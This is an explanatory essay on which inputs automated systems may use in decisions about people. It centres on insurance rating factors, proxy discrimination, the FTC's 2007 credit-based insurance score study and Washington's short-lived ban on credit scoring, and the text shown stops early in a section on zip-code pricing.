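# Which inputs an AI system may use when it makes decisions about people

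## How inputs shape a decision, and why some are forbidden

Automated systems now set insurance premiums, grant or refuse loans, and screen job applicants. They base these decisions on inputs, which are pieces of information about a person or thing, such as a driver's age or the make of a car. Machine-learning engineers call them features. Someone has to decide which inputs a system may use. Allowing more inputs lets the system find new predictors, but it may also let the system infer race, sex or poverty from data that look neutral.

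In many settings, race and sex are protected characteristics, meaning the law forbids or limits decisions based on them. Most of the dispute is over the other information a company might have about a person.

Much of the experience with regulating inputs comes from insurance, where regulators have ruled on them for decades. Insurers call an input used to set a premium a rating factor. *Google Street View image of a house predicts car accident risk* (Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński, 2019) lists the classic rating factors for car insurance as the driver's age, the car, past accidents and geography. Insurers represent geography by territory, an area often built from zip codes. Some insurers add a credit-based insurance score, which comes from a person's credit file but predicts insurance claims instead of loan default. Others use telematics, meaning data on how, when and where someone drives,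 recorded by a device, the car or a phone. Colorado law calls newer inputs of this kind external consumer data, meaning information about a person that supplements or replaces an insurer's traditional rating factors.

### From inputs to a price

Insurers usually calculate a car premium by multiplying a base premium by a number for each rating factor, such as sex or age. This number, called a relativity, depends on the driver's category within that factor. A 2019 conference paper by Kelvin and colleagues gives a made-up plan with a base premium of $850. The relativity for sex is 0.975 for women and 1.000 for men. For age, it is 1.250 for drivers under 25 and 1.150 for those aged 26 to 30. A 28-year-old woman would pay 850 × 0.975 × 1.150, or about $953.

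The relativities come out of a model that the insurer fits to past claims. Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, describe the standard method. A generalized linear model, or GLM, predicts an average μ for each person from inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Software estimates the coefficients (the βs) from the claims record. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, which is the rating plan. The β₀ term becomes the base amount and every other term becomes a relativity. In an example from Goldburd and colleagues, the model predicts the size of a claim from age and marital status, with β₀ = 5.8, a coefficient of 0.1 per year of age and one of −0.15 for being married. For a married driver of 25, the predicted claim is 330.30 × 12.182 × 0.861, or about $3,464. Multiplying that by the expected number of claims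 gives the expected cost of insuring this driver. They favour products over sums partly because a sum can produce a negative premium. It also makes little sense to add the same $500 for a traffic violation to a $1,000 premium and a $10,000 one, whereas a 10% surcharge works for both.

An organization still has to turn a prediction into a decision. An insurer adds expenses and profit to the expected cost of claims, and may adjust the price for reasons unrelated to claims. A lender uses the predicted chance of default to set an interest rate or refuse the loan. An employer might interview everyone who scores above a cut-off.

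Because the plan multiplies its factors together, anyone can calculate how one factor changes a bill. Hunstad (1995), in *Measuring and Modifying the Effect of Auto Rating Factors*, imagines an insurer whose mileage relativities run from 0.50 for the least-driven cars to 1.60 for those driven more than 15,000 miles a year. A car driven 7,000 miles has a relativity of 0.75 and costs $58.50 to insure. Without the mileage factor, it would cost $78.00. The bill for a second car, driven 14,000 miles, would fall from $641.25 to $534.38.

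Removing a factor from a finished plan has a different effect from fitting a new plan without it, and much of the trouble with forbidden inputs comes from this difference. In *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing*, Chalk, Deacon and colleagues (2025) point out that if a regulator bans credit scores and the insurer refits its model, other inputs that are highly correlated with credit will pick up some of its effect. They add that if women have a relativity of 1 and men a relativity of 2, setting everybody to 1 leaves the insurer collecting too little, so it has to raise the base rate. A ban therefore moves money between customers even when no other input picks up the effect of the banned one.

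### What discovery buys

Discovery here means finding predictors that nobody had listed. For example, Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński took 20,000 car policies from an insurer's Polish portfolio, looked up the policyholders' addresses on Google's satellite and street images, and had annotators record what they saw, including the type, age and condition of the house. Five of the seven features improved on the claims predictions of the insurer's own model, which already used zip codes. Adding them raised the average Gini coefficient, here a measure of how well a model ranks customers by risk, from 38.2% to 40.1%. All the insurer's existing factors together had raised it by about 8 points over a model with no inputs. The sample is small for events as rare as claims, and the scores varied a good deal between resamples, but the house features improved the score in 18 of 20 trials.

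Modelers can discover new predictors by combining existing data in new ways, as well as by collecting new data. A gradient boosting machine adds up the results of many small decision trees, which lets it test thresholds and interactions that no analyst specified. On a set of aircraft accident records, Chalk and colleagues found that their generalized linear model (GLM) performed about 10% worse than a gradient boosting machine with 1,000 trees. They still prefer the GLM for pricing because people can explain its prices, and they use the larger model to look for ideas. The larger model fitted its training data much better than it fitted data held back from training, so some of those ideas will be noise.

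The direct benefit of using more inputs is greater accuracy, which serves broader aims in insurance. The actuarial profession's *Risk Classification Statement of Principles* says that classifying risks should protect the insurance system's finances, be fair, and let economic incentives work so that cover is widely available. An insurer that cannot tell low-risk from high-risk people within a group may refuse to cover the whole group. Similarly, *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis 2022) notes that nontraditional data can open credit to people without enough credit history to score. Prices based on behaviour also influence it, since a driver who pays by the mile has a reason to drive less. Matching prices more closely to risk limits adverse selection, the tendency of high-risk people to buy more cover, and low-risk people less, when an insurer charges both the same.

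It is less clear how much the public gains from this. An insurer that identifies careful drivers first mostly takes them from a rival, and total claims don't change unless people drive differently or buy cover they would otherwise have gone without. Hunstad reports the argument that insurers competing this way are trying to avoid bad risks, which distracts them from lowering overheads and improving service. Hunstad also cites an estimate that limiting rating factors would cause a small direct efficiency loss and a larger indirect cost, by weakening incentives to control claims.

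### Grounds for forbidding an input that works

The clearest reason to forbid an input is that it is itself a protected characteristic. Legislators have decided that some ways of sorting people are wrong even when they are accurate and profitable. The European Union, for example, does not let insurers use sex in pricing, even if they can show that it predicts claims.

An input may also be a proxy for a protected characteristic, meaning that it predicts the outcome partly or wholly because it is correlated with that characteristic. Deleting race or sex from the data does not remove proxies. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) explains that when inputs are correlated, the protected information can be inferred from the remaining inputs, and that fitting a complex model often does this unintentionally. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized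 Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes machine-learning models as, in effect, reconstructing the forbidden attribute from neutral features. A more accurate model can also widen disparities, as Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) found in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* when they compared a method built from decision trees with a GLM.

Identifying proxies is much harder than defining the word. Some writers call an input a proxy if it correlates highly with the protected characteristic, others if it carries no information beyond that correlation. Gillis doubts that either test works in lending, because most traditional lending inputs correlate with a protected characteristic and few are only proxies. Even zip codes carry real information about default, for instance through local house prices. In Gillis's simulation on Boston mortgage data, removing race and the ten inputs most correlated with it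 narrowed the gap in predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers but did not close it. The ordinary mortgage inputs, taken together, also identified Black borrowers more accurately than their postal area did. So a regulator who bans suspicious-looking inputs one by one can still leave a combination that predicts the protected characteristic.

An input can also be wrong for a decision because it predicts something other than what the decision is for. An insurance premium is supposed to reflect the cost of insuring someone, and a customer's willingness to pay doesn't indicate that cost. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found home and car insurers identifying the customers least likely to switch and raising their prices year after year, a practice known as price walking. In its interim findings, reported in Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*, it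 estimated that about six million customers lost out and could together save around £1.2bn a year. Since 1 January 2022 an insurer may not charge a renewing customer more than it would charge an equivalent new one. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, found that the extra that existing home customers paid fell from £95.38 to £49.17 on average. Renewing car customers, who are better risks than new ones, went from paying £20.76 less than new customers to paying £109.19 less. The evaluation linked the rules to a fall of £6.63 in the average car premium and found no significant effect on home premiums. The FCA did not ban the underlying practice of setting prices by willingness to pay, which the trade calls price optimisation. It judged that a complete ban could weaken competition and leave consumers worse off, according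 to a passage quoted in Actuarial Post's *Willis Towers Watson comments on the FCA GI pricing report*.

People also object to inputs on more everyday grounds. Some object to inputs outside a person's control, which explains some of the resistance to credit-based scores. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) cites research in which policymakers balked at the idea that people might deserve to pay more because they earn little. Others object when they can't see a causal link between the input and the outcome. The same paper recounts the argument that women's car claims cost less because women drive fewer miles, so mileage is a legitimate input and sex only a rough substitute for it. An input can also be inaccurate. Gillis cites a Federal Trade Commission study in which 21% of a sample of consumers had a confirmed error in at least one of three credit reports. Inputs can be intrusive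 too. Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński observe that a customer who gives an insurer an address has not necessarily agreed to let it record what the house looks like. None of these objections works well as a flat rule. For example, age is outside anyone's control, but it is one of the most widely used rating factors in the world.

### A worked example

A hypothetical insurer has customers in two groups of equal size, A and B. In A, 20% of people have poor credit, compared with 60% in B. A customer's expected claims are 500 a year, plus 100 if they have poor credit and another 100 if they belong to B. The insurer fits three models, one using both credit and group membership, one using credit alone, and one using neither, and charges each customer the predicted cost.

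| Inputs in the model | A, good credit | A, poor credit | B, good credit | B, poor credit | Average in A | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and group | 500 | 600 | 600 | 700 | 520 | 660 |
| Credit only | 533 | 675 | 533 | 675 | 562 | 618 |
| Neither | 590 | 590 | 590 | 590 | 590 | 590 |

The middle row can be explained by assuming 100 people in each group. Of the 120 people with good credit, 40 come from B, so a third have the extra 100 for belonging to B, and the average cost for all 120 is 533. The 80 people with poor credit, 60 of whom come from B, have an average cost of 675. Poor credit therefore appears to add 142, but only 100 of that is due to credit. The other 42 arises because people with poor credit are more likely to belong to B.

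When a model leaves out a protected characteristic, its other inputs can stand in for it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and it can occur without intent or complicated software. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes the general case, in which the price without the protected characteristic is an average of the prices with it, weighted by the probability that someone with those other inputs belongs to each group. The price therefore includes, by definition, a guess about group membership.

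Under the credit-only model, someone in A with poor credit pays 675 and someone in B with good credit pays 533, though each has an expected cost of 600. Group B as a whole pays less than its claims cost, but still pays 57 more than A on average. This is disparate impact, in which a rule that does not mention a protected group produces worse results for it. Of the 57, 40 comes from credit's own effect, because poor credit is 40 percentage points more common in B, and only 17 comes from the proxy effect. Somebody who objects to proxies would therefore object to the 17, while somebody who objects to unequal results would object to the full 57.

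Charging everyone 590 removes the gap, but people in A with good credit then pay 90 more than they cost. A competitor that looks at credit can offer them a lower price, which is how adverse selection starts.

In this example, removing each input brings the two averages closer, but that depends on the numbers. *Big Data and Discrimination*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, warns that forbidding inputs can increase disparities, and a small change to the example shows how. Suppose that membership of A, instead of B, adds to claims, and adds only 20. With both inputs, A pays 540 on average and B pays 560. Without group membership, the averages become 532 and 568, so the gap grows from 20 to about 37. It grows because the model can no longer charge B less to reflect the effect of group membership on claims.

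To measure the 42, an insurer has to fit the model to claims twice, once without group membership and once with it. Huang and Hooker (2026) use this type of comparison to test for proxies in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. They flag an input if its coefficient shifts by a statistically significant amount and by more than 10%. Credit's coefficient shifts from 142 to 100, or about 30%. If an auditor ran the same comparison on the credit-only model's premiums instead of on claims, it would show no shift, because those premiums depend only on credit. Both versions of the test require a record of who belongs to which group, and so does keeping credit in the model while charging only the 100.

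### Three kinds of rule

A prohibited list allows any input except those listed. It is the traditional form of anti-discrimination law and takes the least work at the outset, because the regulator only has to name the inputs and check that insurers leave them out. It also leaves insurers free to look for new predictive inputs. In the example, a prohibited list that names group membership produces the credit-only model, with the 42 inside it. The regulator then has to deal with proxies, with the difficulties that Gillis describes, and keep adding to the list as new data arrive. A less obvious drawback is that insurers may stop collecting a prohibited input, and without that data they cannot measure what their other inputs are proxies for. Boonen and colleagues note that many European insurers responded this way to the ban on sex in pricing.

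An approved list allows only the inputs on it. New data are excluded until somebody makes a case for them, so the regulator must judge each input in advance and say by what standard. Gillis considers several possible standards for lending and finds problems with all of them. If inputs must predict default, the algorithm can identify them better than the regulator can. If they must be inputs that lenders have traditionally used, people without a credit history remain excluded from credit. If they must have a causal connection with repayment, the regulator needs a true model of why people repay, and nobody has one. One proposal that Gillis discusses is meant to replace judgement with a calculation. It splits each input into a part that predicts creditworthiness and a leftover part, and excludes the input if the leftover is correlated with a protected characteristic. Gillis's wider worry is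 that a short list reduces accuracy, and that the people harmed by this may be the ones the rule was meant to protect.

An outcome test judges a system by its results for different groups instead of by its inputs. Automated pricing suits this kind of test unusually well because the same customer profile returns the same price every time. *Big Data and Discrimination* proposes that regulators test pricing rules before lenders use them. Huang and Hooker would have the regulator settle on a fairness criterion, the protected characteristic and how to measure it, the factors that may legitimately explain a difference, the size of gap to tolerate, and a representative sample of customers, all before anyone sees the data. In their scheme, a firm passes only if the data show that the gap is within the tolerance, and a sample too small to tell counts as neither a pass nor a fail.

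Whether the credit-only model passes such a test depends on those choices. Group B pays 57 more on an average premium of 590, a gap of nearly 10%. That exceeds the 5% limit that Huang and Hooker take from a Colorado draft. But the model passes a test that requires only that one group's average be at least 80% of the other's, since 562 is 91% of 618. And if the regulator accepts credit as a legitimate factor, the test compares people with the same credit, who all pay the same, so the gap disappears. A regulator who adopts an outcome test therefore still has to rule on inputs, by deciding which ones can justify the model's results rather than which ones may go into it.

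Audits are difficult in practice because insurers often do not know their customers' race. Auditors therefore infer it from names and addresses, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines how this can distort the disparity they measure. The result can also depend on the statistical formula. When Huang and Hooker tested premiums from 34 Illinois car insurers for proxy discrimination, the standard formula, which treats the two fitted models as if they came from independent data, flagged none of the insurers, while the corrected formula flagged 16. They also cite research in which firms that expect a demand for equal results invest less in accurate models, in the settings where better models would matter most.

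## Credit scores in car and home insurance

American insurers used credit records long before they could buy scores based on them. Some refused home insurance to applicants with a recent bankruptcy. In 1993 Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, introduced the first modern credit-based insurance score, which predicted claims on home policies. It added one for car policies in 1995, and the data company ChoicePoint launched a competitor around the same time. This history comes from *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. By then, the fifteen largest car insurers, which together held 72% of the market, all used scores.

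Competition spread the use of credit data among insurers. In the early 1990s, the insurer Progressive moved into the market for lower-risk drivers. It used better risk prediction to find people whose insurers were overcharging them and offered them the same cover for less. Rivals who lost those customers had a strong reason to improve their own predictions, and many turned to credit data.

To build a score, a developer takes a sample of past policies and fits a model that predicts the claims on each policy from the customer's credit file at the start of it. Most models predict claims as a loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums collected. Premiums already reflect factors such as age and driving record, so a credit item that predicts the loss ratio adds information that the premium left out. Late payments, balances close to the limit, recent applications for credit and department-store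 cards usually make a score worse, while old accounts make it better.

Nobody in this process needs to know why credit predicts claims. *Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) points out that actuaries include a variable if it improves the forecast. The paper also uses an Allstate rate filing from Oklahoma to calculate how much the score can affect a premium. For one ordinary house and owner, changing only the insurance score moved the annual premium from $5,775 to $9,334. An owner with no score would pay $7,504.

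### Why credit might predict claims

Blonz and colleagues treat a customer's expected claims as the product of three things: the chance of a damaging event, the damage if it happens, and the chance that the customer files a claim. Customers with low credit scores could have higher values for any of the three.

One explanation for the link between credit scores and insurance claims is character. Someone who pays bills on time may also drive cautiously and fix the roof before it leaks. The FTC report cites a 2007 article that makes a psychological version of this argument, but the article draws on studies of money habits in some people and driving habits in others, so it can't show that the two go together in the same person. Other explanations involve circumstances, such as money trouble distracting a driver. Households with low scores may also put more miles on a car because more drivers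 share it, and insurers find mileage hard to measure accurately. The FTC found little data on any of these explanations.

The skipped-maintenance explanation is easier to test. If drivers with low scores cost more in claims because of problems like worn brakes, scores should matter less for newer cars. Among cars from 1992 or earlier, the FTC found that drivers in the lowest tenth of scores cost 1.81 times as much in property damage claims as those in the highest tenth. Among cars from 1997 or later, the figure was 1.68, so maintenance may explain a little of the relationship but not much. Blonz and colleagues found a similar result for houses. Among houses less than 15 years old, the extra premium that owners with very low scores paid was about $305, compared with $360 among all houses. But new houses are cheaper to insure anyway, and the extra amount barely changed as a share of the premium.

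They also checked whether people with low scores file dubious claims more often. If so, the gap in premiums should be wider in states where insurers spend more on investigating and fighting claims, but it isn't. This test is crude because it compares whole states.

In home insurance, the best-supported explanation for the link between low credit scores and claims is a shortage of cash. A homeowner with savings may pay to fix a burst pipe without claiming, while one without savings has to claim. Using US Treasury data for 2018 to 2022, Blonz and colleagues found that zip codes with lower average credit scores had more frequent but, on average, smaller claims. They also found that insurers charge low scorers more for the same predicted disaster damage. By 2024, an extra dollar of expected damage added about $1.10 to the premium of an owner with a very low score and about $0.90 to that of an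 owner with a very high one. This difference accounts for about $68, or 19%, of the premium gap between those groups.

None of this is conclusive. Smaller claims could reflect cheaper houses, and the pricing of disaster risk is evidence of what insurers expect rather than how customers behave. But if the explanation is right, it complicates the idea that prices simply match risk, because people with low scores would be paying more partly because they claim for damage that a richer neighbour covers out of savings.

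Lack of savings also explains less of the pattern in car insurance. In the FTC's data, drivers in the lowest tenth of scores had 5.65 property damage liability claims per hundred cars a year, against 3.17 in the highest tenth. These claims are for damage to someone else's property, so the policyholder's savings matter less, although a driver with cash can settle privately. If low scorers claimed more often for small dents, their average claim should also be smaller. But the average barely varied with score, except in comprehensive cover, which pays for theft, fire, vandalism and similar losses. Low scorers had larger claims there, and the FTC suspected car theft was the reason.

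### The federal study of 2007

Congress ordered the FTC study in 2003, mainly because of worries that scores were a way of charging people by race. The FTC used policies that five insurers, which together had 27% of the car insurance market, had in force between July 2000 and June 2001. Each policy came with a ChoicePoint score. Insurers do not record race, so the FTC added it from Social Security records, a list of Hispanic surnames and census data. It used the median income of each customer's census tract as a stand-in for the customer's income. It then weighted the sample to resemble car owners nationally, and checked the claims against a database that most large insurers contribute to.

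Scores predicted claims under all four main types of cover. After allowing for age, driving history and other standard rating factors, customers in the lowest tenth of scores cost insurers 1.7 times as much as those in the highest tenth for property damage and about twice as much for the other three types, mostly because they made more claims. But a score is a weak predictor for any one person, since even the lowest tenth made only about 12 collision claims per hundred cars in a year.

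The FTC estimated the effect of scores on premiums by comparing each customer's predicted claims in a model with scores and a model without. It could not measure the effect directly, because insurers had set most of the premiums in its data without using scores. It assumed that competition keeps premiums roughly in line with predicted claims. Adding scores lowered predicted claims for 59% of customers, by a median of 13%, and raised them for 41%, by a median of 16%.

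These changes affected racial and ethnic groups differently. Among African Americans, 26% had scores in the lowest tenth and 3% in the highest tenth, compared with 19% and 5% among Hispanics. Adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income moved the median African American only from the 23rd percentile to the 27th.

| Group | Median score, as a percentile of all customers | Change in average predicted claims when scores are used | Same change, after controlling for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income |
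|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 23rd | +10.0% | +8.9% |
| Hispanics | 32nd | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Asians | 52nd | −4.9% | −4.8% |
| Non-Hispanic whites | 54th | −1.6% | −1.4% |

The figure for Asians surprised the FTC, because their scores were much like those of whites. The explanation was that adding scores reduced the weight the models put on whether a customer was new to the insurer and had bought a low limit of liability cover, both of which were common among Asian and Hispanic customers. For Hispanics, the score was harmful on average through its own effect, but it also reduced the harm from these other inputs.

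### How the FTC tested for a proxy

The last column of the table comes from a three-step test. The FTC first checked whether scores predict claims among people of the same race or ethnicity. If they didn't, scores could predict claims overall only by acting as a substitute for race. Scores did predict claims within every group, although the minority samples were small and the results varied erratically from one tenth of the score range to the next.

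The next step was to check whether average claims differed between racial and ethnic groups after allowing for the other rating factors, because scores can have a proxy effect only if they do. Insurers had paid out 48% more for African Americans than for non-Hispanic whites on bodily injury cover, 43% more on collision and 63% more on comprehensive. For Hispanics the differences were 25%, 33% and 45%. On property damage the difference for African Americans was only 1%, so scores could have almost no proxy effect there.

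The FTC then fitted its claims model twice, with scores in both versions but race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income only in the second. If scores predicted claims partly because they stood in for race, their effect should shrink in the second version. The effect shrank somewhat for three types of coverage. The ratio of claim costs for the lowest-scoring tenth to those for the highest-scoring tenth fell from 2.20 to 2.10 for bodily injury, from 2.03 to 1.93 for collision and from 1.95 to 1.74 for comprehensive. For property damage it rose slightly, from 1.70 to 1.73.

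To get a figure for each group, the FTC recalculated everyone's predicted claims using the score effects from the second version. It kept the effects of the other rating factors from the first version, left out the effects of race, ethnicity and income, and scaled the predictions up to match total claims. Scores then raised average predicted claims for African Americans by 8.9% instead of 10.0%. The difference of 1.1 percentage points is the proxy effect, which is 0.7 points for Hispanics.

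The proxy effect is therefore a small part of what scores add to each group's average. It made up about the same share of the effect of some familiar rating factors. For example, the FTC's measure of local accident risk raised predicted claims for African Americans by 5.4%, or by 4.7% with the controls.

The 1.1 figure could be too high or too low. The largest change was in comprehensive cover, where the FTC's measure of local risk was a poor guide to car theft because it was based on accidents. The race controls may therefore have reflected differences in theft between neighbourhoods, which would exaggerate the proxy effect. But surnames and census blocks identify people's ethnicity and race imprecisely, and imprecise controls tend to make a proxy effect look smaller than it is.

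### The search for a fairer score

Congress had also asked whether someone could build a score that predicted claims equally well but differed less between groups. The FTC first built an ordinary score, choosing the 15 most useful of 180 credit variables without regard to race. It then tried three alternatives.

One alternative score controlled for race, ethnicity and income during variable selection, to avoid including any variable just because it predicted race. It included 13 of the original 15 variables. Another was built using data from only non-Hispanic white customers. More of its variables changed, but they were of the same kinds, such as missed payments, heavy debts and recent credit applications. Both scores predicted claims about as well as the original, and the differences between groups were almost as large. This fits with the small proxy effect. If little of a score's predictive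 power comes from race, removing that part won't narrow the gap much.

The remaining approach penalised variables for predicting race, however well they predicted claims, and the resulting score did not use missed payments at all. The share of African Americans in the lowest tenth of scores fell from 27% to 14%, but the score became much worse at predicting claims. The FTC concluded that no readily available method would achieve both aims, but accepted that someone might still find one. Its search used the methods of 2007 and covered only credit variables that ChoicePoint had developed for its own scores.

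### The argument over the study

The commissioners voted 4–1 to issue the report, according to the FTC. Pamela Jones Harbour voted against it because she thought the data were not good enough. The FTC can legally compel companies to hand over information, and it had done so with 99 oil companies for a study of petrol prices. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, Harbour (2007) complained that the FTC had relied on data that insurers volunteered for this report. The data came from an industry-sponsored study, and some of the insurers in that study refused to share theirs with the FTC. High-risk drivers were probably under-represented. Nobody outside the industry could check how the insurers had selected the records, and Harbour thought the true proxy effect might be larger.

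Three of the other commissioners, Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007), answered in a joint statement, *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras, Commissioner William E. Kovacic*. They argued that the insurers had given written assurances about the data in March 2007, and could hardly have manipulated the results on race because they didn't know their customers' race. They also pointed to Texas, where the state regulator had used its authority to get data directly from six insurers. The regulator also found that lower scores went with higher claims, and that African Americans and Hispanics had lower scores on average.

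The Texas result is a good answer on those two findings, and the shared claims database also supports the first. The Texas result is a weaker answer on the size of the proxy effect, because a slanted choice of customers could affect that estimate and the joint statement gave no independent figure. Jon Leibowitz voted for the report and accepted that scores were not mainly a proxy, but he wrote in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* (2007) that the results were "no cause for celebration".

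Insurers and consumer groups drew opposite conclusions from the FTC's numbers. An industry group said that regulators "should be very comfortable" with scoring, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Finds Use of Credit Helps Consumers, Insurer Group Says* (2007). Four consumer and civil rights groups called on Congress to ban scoring, saying that the study had found it to be a proxy for race even with data "handpicked by the industry". Their statement, the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007), also complained that nobody had explained the link between credit and claims, and argued that without an explanation insurers could price on hair colour.

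The FTC found a proxy effect but called it small because it compared 1.1 with 10.0. The groups cared more about the 10.0, but they went too far in saying that there was scant evidence of a meaningful connection between scores and losses. The FTC found that connection in every dataset it looked at, though the reason for it was unknown. More data on claims won't settle whether a rating factor needs a known reason.

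### Home insurance and Washington's ban

The 2007 study covered only car insurance. The FTC planned a companion study of home insurance, but nearly two decades later, Blonz and colleagues found only one earlier study of homeowners' claims and credit, from Texas. They linked 70 million home insurance policies from 2015 to 2024 to mortgage records and estimates of each property's disaster risk. They then compared owners in the bottom fifth of credit scores (below about 671) with those in the top fifth (above about 788), holding cover, deductible and location constant.

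In 2024 the bottom fifth of credit scores paid about $550 a year more, or 24% of the average premium. The gap was just as wide after controlling for predicted disaster damage, so living in riskier places did not explain it. Over the whole period, going from the top to the bottom fifth of credit scores added about as much to a premium as going from the safest to the most exposed fifth of properties.

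A gap like this could exist even if insurers didn't use credit scores. People with high scores might shop around more, or get discounts for buying home and car insurance together. To find out how much of the gap was due to insurers' use of scores, Blonz and colleagues studied Washington State, which had briefly banned the practice.

On 23 March 2021 Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, issued an emergency rule against credit scoring in car, home and renters insurance. The CARES Act, a federal pandemic law, had shielded many borrowers' credit records, and the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2021) warned that scores could plummet once that protection ended. Insurers sued but failed to get an injunction. The ban took effect on 20 June (PropertyCasualty360, *Washington's final word on credit scoring*, 2022). On 8 October 2021 a judge struck it down, finding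 no justification for bypassing normal rulemaking procedures (Peninsula Daily News, *State insurance commissioner adopts credit scoring ban*, 2022).

Kreidler then went through the normal procedures and adopted a second rule, which was due to start on 4 March 2022. A different judge, Indu Thomas, suspended it in February, Insurance Journal (2022) reported, and overturned it on 29 July. This time the objection was to the commissioner's power. Thomas held that his general authority to prevent unfairly discriminatory premiums could not override a state statute that specifically allows insurers to use credit scoring. Kreidler decided not to appeal, and a final order followed on 29 August, according to the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2022). The second rule never came into force, so the ban operated only under the first, for less than four months.

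The ban lasted long enough to measure its effect, because home policies renew once a year. It applied to owners who happened to renew between June and October, but not to similar owners who renewed in the spring. Blonz and colleagues followed the same mortgages over time, which removes the effect of anything fixed about the house or its owner. Relative to the middle fifth of credit scores, premiums fell by about $175 a year for the bottom fifth and rose by about $100 for the top fifth. By October the ban had erased about 70% of the premium gap between credit groups. The gap came back when insurers could use scores again, and by September 2022 it was as wide as before.

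The ban did not change how much cover homeowners bought or what deductible they chose. It also did not affect how many fell behind on their mortgages or paid them off early, as one would expect from a change of at most $175 a year. Blonz and colleagues suggest that inertia may explain why cover did not change, as it does in health insurance. The lack of adverse selection over four months is therefore weak evidence about what would happen over ten years.

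They also conclude that insurers cannot easily reproduce credit-based prices from other inputs. Evidence from Washington alone can't establish that, because the state's rule let insurers replace their credit factors with a single neutral factor that kept total premiums constant. An insurer could comply by deleting credit from its existing plan without refitting the model, which would have let other inputs pick up credit's effect. An insurer that expected to win in court had little reason to refit.

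Better evidence comes from California, Maryland and Massachusetts, which have kept credit out of home insurance pricing since the early 2000s. Insurers there have had years to find substitutes, yet the gap between the top and bottom fifths is less than half of what it is elsewhere. When Blonz and colleagues compared successive owners of the same house, owners with very low scores paid $55 more than those with very high scores in the three states and $239 more in the rest of the country. Other differences in how these states regulate insurance may explain part of the smaller gap. Still, it suggests that insurers can't easily reconstruct the credit score from other inputs.

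The study covers only homeowners with mortgages, and it uses their ordinary credit scores instead of their insurance scores, though the two are closely related. It has no record of individual claims, so it cannot show whether prices under the ban moved further from the actual cost of insuring each person. It also does not measure race, which Congress had asked the FTC about.

### The law and the case for each side

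Most states regulate credit-based insurance scores without forbidding them. By June 2006, 48 states had taken some action, and 27 of them had closely followed a model law that an association of state insurance legislators released in 2002. The model law bars insurers from refusing, cancelling or raising the price of a policy solely because of credit. It also requires them to tell applicants that they use credit, explain any decision that goes against the applicant, and recalculate the price if a credit report is wrong. An insurer can comply with the "solely" rule by considering any other factor alongside credit, so the rule does little to limit how much credit affects prices.

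Few states ban the use of credit scores in insurance outright. For home insurance, Blonz and colleagues count only California, Maryland and Massachusetts as limiting the use of credit in setting premiums. For car insurance, the FTC listed Hawaii, which banned the use of scores by statute, and California and Massachusetts, which kept scores out through their approval of rates. New Jersey had dropped an earlier ban.

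Insurers defend credit scores as accurate, quick and cheap to use. The American Insurance Association told the FTC that more precise pricing lets its members accept greater risk, and several insurers said that they now covered people they would previously have turned away. The FTC found this plausible but received almost no data to support it. It also looked at the state-run programmes that insure drivers whom no company will take. These programmes' share of the market fell in the late 1990s, as the use of scores spread, but it fell in nearly the same pattern in states that did not allow scores.

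The evidence on adverse selection is no stronger. Lower-risk drivers in the FTC's data chose higher deductibles, as adverse selection would produce, but adding scores to the analysis did not remove the pattern. Most states require drivers to carry liability cover, and mortgage lenders usually require home insurance, so customers whose premiums rise are limited in how much cover they can drop.

A more persuasive argument against a ban is that it would raise premiums for some people, possibly for more people than it would lower them. The FTC calculated that 59% of drivers would pay less if insurers used scores than if they didn't. A ban could also push insurers to spend money on finding substitutes for scores, or to advertise only where they expect to reach people with good credit.

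Critics answer that a credit record is a bad basis for a price that people can't avoid paying. Illness, job loss or a clerical error can ruin a score without making anyone a worse driver, and insurers have a less obvious reason than lenders to care whether someone repays debts. Among homeowners with very low scores, insurance rose from 17% of the mortgage payment in 2020 to 24% in 2024. Blonz and colleagues found that an owner with a credit score of 620 pays more interest each year than one with a score of 800, by about 0.4% of the mortgage balance, and pays about the same amount extra for insurance.

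Thomas agreed with much of this. She said that the rule did protect people from discrimination and that a policy based on creditworthiness has a disparate impact on communities of color. But she ruled against Kreidler, holding that as commissioner he lacked the power to make the rule. Mark Mullet, who chaired the state senate committee responsible for insurance, had told the court that the legislature should decide whether social concerns justify banning an actuarially sound practice. Kreidler said he had always agreed that the legislature must address the issue.

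## Zip codes and territory

Insurers were pricing by place long before they used credit scores. According to ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, a 1972 Illinois law requires each car insurer to charge the same for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago. Insurers can still vary the price of property damage cover between neighbourhoods, and they can charge the whole city more than its suburbs.

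### Why an address predicts claims and race

An insurer can use a driver's address to learn about the roads they drive on. Crowded streets lead to more collisions, and thieves steal more cars in some neighbourhoods than in others. The same accident can also cost more in one place than another, because garages and hospitals charge different rates and injured people may be more likely to sue. Eric Poe, who runs the insurer CURE, told The Markup (2024), a newsroom that investigates technology, that shady fees and the related legal costs in Detroit had cost the company millions.

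The price of insurance may itself create some of the risk. One Michigan insurer listed uninsured drivers among the reasons some areas cost more to cover. Before the state changed its law in 2019, premiums in Detroit were so high that an estimated 60% of the city's drivers had no insurance.

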